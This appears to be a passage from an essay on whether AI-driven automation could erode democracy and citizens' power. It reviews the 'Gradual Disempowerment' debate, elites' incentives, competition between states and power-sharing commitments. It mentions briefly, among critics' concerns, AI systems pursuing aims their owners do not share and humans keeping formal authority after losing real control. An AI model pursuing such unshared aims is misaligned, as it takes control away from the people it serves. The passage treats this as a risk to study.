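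Existing democracies have often proved sturdy, and Andersen and Ross think oil has not, on average, harmed them. But the danger may grow quickly once a democracy starts to weaken. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a complete breakdown. They also found that economic development made a slide less likely to start but did not help stop one. Fast growth from AI might therefore do little to help a democracy that was already sliding.

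### Who would still have power

Von Knebel reviews the main explanations for why democracies arise and survive, and asks what each implies about the effects of AI. He concludes that large-scale automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. Elites would gain less from ordinary people's work and lose more if voters redistributed wealth. AI could also help dictators process the information that Soviet planners could not handle. The most stable outcome might resemble today's Gulf states, where citizens receive services but have little power.

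Von Knebel's review leaves out some of the evidence that fits this argument worst. It focuses on cases in which leaders chose democracy or helped bring it about, and it sets revolutions aside, which makes bargains between rulers and citizens look more important. In Treisman's count, rulers' mistakes contributed to far more transitions than deliberate bargains did. Von Knebel warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, and that many other factors could explain the patterns.

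Carvalho further argues that elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. His argument also assumes that elites act only on what they need from other people, but Britain spent heavily to suppress a slave trade from which it had profited.

Some critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" accept that AI could concentrate power but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose it. They argue that if machines do the work and earn no wages, all the income goes to people who own capital. They add that the leaders of the most powerful governments and companies are few enough to reach agreements, and that honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. These critics see greater danger in a few people ending up with nearly all the power, or in AI systems pursuing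 aims their owners do not share.

Defenders of the paper reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, but someone without wages could lose everything at once. They also argue that people can keep formal authority after losing real control. For example, British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he no longer decides how high they are or how the government spends them. The comparison is imperfect, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and an invasion, not just by gradually handing work over to capable officials.

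This dispute is mostly about what would happen to the people at the top. Both sides think most citizens could lose much of their influence if they depended on wages and those wages disappeared. Owning capital would help, but in the United States the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of the shares held by households. Wider ownership would give more people an income of their own, but it would give them political leverage only if they could also control or withdraw what they owned.

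Other economists and officials expect higher productivity to make existing welfare states easier to afford. The OECD's *Megatrends and the future of social protection* found no evidence that automation had yet destroyed more jobs than it created, and argued that growth from technology could help pay for social protection. Bastani and colleagues' results support part of this view, since existing services become more affordable in their main scenario. Neither work establishes whether a government would choose to keep paying for them.

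### Competition between states

Rulers who want to look after people may still lose to rivals who don't, through the kind of competition MacInnes and colleagues describe in their account of bronze and iron weapons.

Suppose two states each produce 60 units, and spending 30 on schools and health care raises output to 100. The state that spends has 70 left and the one that doesn't has 60, so looking after people makes a state stronger. If machines produce 100 in both states whatever happens to the people, the state that spends still has 70 left, but its rival has 100 and can use the extra 30 for weapons or computers.

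*Technological change and the international system* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) finds that over the past two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and that governments' efforts to promote technology were related to fears of foreign rivals. This is some evidence that competition would make it hard for governments to hold back from automating their armies and industries, but it doesn't show that they would also stop caring for their citizens.

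Rulers may also extract heavily from their people when they face no foreign threat. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's view that foreign competition drives rulers to extract more, arguing that leaders have reason to maximise their resources even without it. If that is right, a treaty that ended the arms race would not by itself protect citizens.

Competition might also be too weak to force governments to abandon people. If AI raised output from 100 to 1,000, the share needed to spend 30 on citizens would fall from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. And states can survive without copying the most warlike ones. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, although its alliance with the United States has helped.

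The commitment problem gives people a reason to bargain early, while others still need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AI overtakes human abilities are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The legal form of such an agreement would matter. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to create a fund from the state's oil revenue, and the constitution still prevents politicians from spending the money saved in it. But ordinary law governed the yearly payments to residents from the fund's earnings. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut that year's payment roughly in half, to $1,022 each, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.
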